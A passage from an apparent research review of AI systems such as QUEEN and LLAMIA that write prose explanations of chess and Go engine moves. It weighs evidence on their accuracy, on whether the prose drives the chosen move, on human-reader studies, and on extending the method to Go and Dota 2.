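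The concept scores are the weakest part of the result. GPT-5.6 Sol rated its own explanations along with the others, and it may have favored its own style. But it also rated Gemini, another company's model, well above QUEEN, so self-preference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On the judge's scale, a 3 means an explanation makes serious false claims about patterns on the board without reaching the wrong verdict. QUEEN makes one such claim in the sample analysis, where it describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that QUEEN's prose is about as coherent as that of the leading language models, but their scores support this only for the moves it discusses, not for its use of concepts.

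### Does the prose produce the move?

To test whether QUEEN just copies Leela's preferred move and attaches an explanation, the researchers took 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them.

This is evidence against exact copying, but an imprecise copy would also differ from the original in such positions. When five moves are almost equally good, a small error in reading Leela's ranking of them is enough to change which one QUEEN picks. Positions where Leela makes a clear mistake and QUEEN doesn't would be better evidence that QUEEN chooses moves independently.

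Even if QUEEN does decide for itself, the decision may not come from its written analysis. In the sample analysis, QUEEN describes the position in general, names 13.Qc2 as the best move, and then explains why a3 and e4 are worse. The written comparison can't have influenced the choice, because QUEEN had already named the move. QUEEN may have made a similar comparison in its activations beforehand, but a reader can't tell from the text whether it did.

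The order may matter, judging by a variant of QUEEN whose first training texts worked through the lines before naming the move. A program wrote these texts by filling templates with Stockfish's hand-written features. The variant started at 2115, compared with 1782 for the version that learned from GPT-5.6 Sol, and was still ahead after three rounds of the loop (2497 against 2346). However, Stockfish had also checked the lines in the template texts, so their quality may explain the difference.

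Several further tests would show more:

- QUEEN could play the same eight engines while giving only its moves. If its rating hardly fell, the prose would contribute little to its choices.
- Researchers could replace the opening paragraph with one from another position, as Parfenova did with whole explanations, and see whether QUEEN names a different move.
- They could change Leela's activations on the square where a later move lands. If the prose reflects the calculation behind the move, the expected line should change when the move does.
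- The paired test would work here too. QUEEN writes that 13.Qc2 supports the centre, and its expected line continues with the pawn's advance to e4, so it should find Qc2 less attractive on a board where that advance is impossible.
- Researchers could measure the prose's move recoverability, with a strong human player as the guesser.

If QUEEN passed these tests, its prose would explain its own choices. It still wouldn't explain Leela's strategy, because QUEEN often plays differently from Leela and learned how to talk about chess from GPT-5.6 Sol.

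### Have people learned from these explanations?

Bhaskar and colleagues didn't test QUEEN's explanations on human readers, but Harini S I and colleagues tested LLAMIA's on twelve players rated 1700 or higher. The players preferred LLAMIA's comments to those of the text-only version in 72% of 180 comparisons. They also read comments on 15 positions and estimated who was winning. In complex positions, their estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with Stockfish's evaluations after reading LLAMIA's comments, 0.28 after reading the text-only version's and 0.15 without any comment. In simple positions, the correlations for the two versions were similar (0.82 and 0.79).

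The comments therefore helped players judge the positions. But the bare comment "White is winning" would help just as much with this task, so the players may not have understood the positions any better. There were also only five complex positions, so one or two could account for much of the difference.

Cui and colleagues report that their descriptions were useful to human players as well as to language models. Their test measures how well someone plays a puzzle with a description of its solution at hand. It doesn't measure whether readers could then solve new positions without the text, which a test of Michie's ultra-strong criterion would have to do.

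### Extending the method to Go and Dota 2

Harini S I and colleagues also built a Go version of LLAMIA that reads KataGo's activations and predicts human moves but doesn't explain them. After training on 8,000 positions, it correctly predicted 48% of moves by 5-kyu players and 50% of moves by 5-dan players, about 11 or 12 percentage points more than a version that received KataGo's top moves as text.

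An equivalent of QUEEN for Go looks feasible. KataGo's network is public, a program could generate questions about liberties and captures, and KataGo with a deep search could replace Stockfish as the judge. But the explanations would probably repeat the judge's errors. If KataGo evaluates a doomed ring of stones as safe, the loop would keep explanations with the same mistake and might reject correct ones.

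Dota 2 would be much harder. Outside researchers can't connect OpenAI Five's activations to a language model because they have no access to them. The training loop also compares the positions after single moves, but one step by one hero hardly changes a team's chance of winning, so the loop would have to compare plans that last a minute or more.
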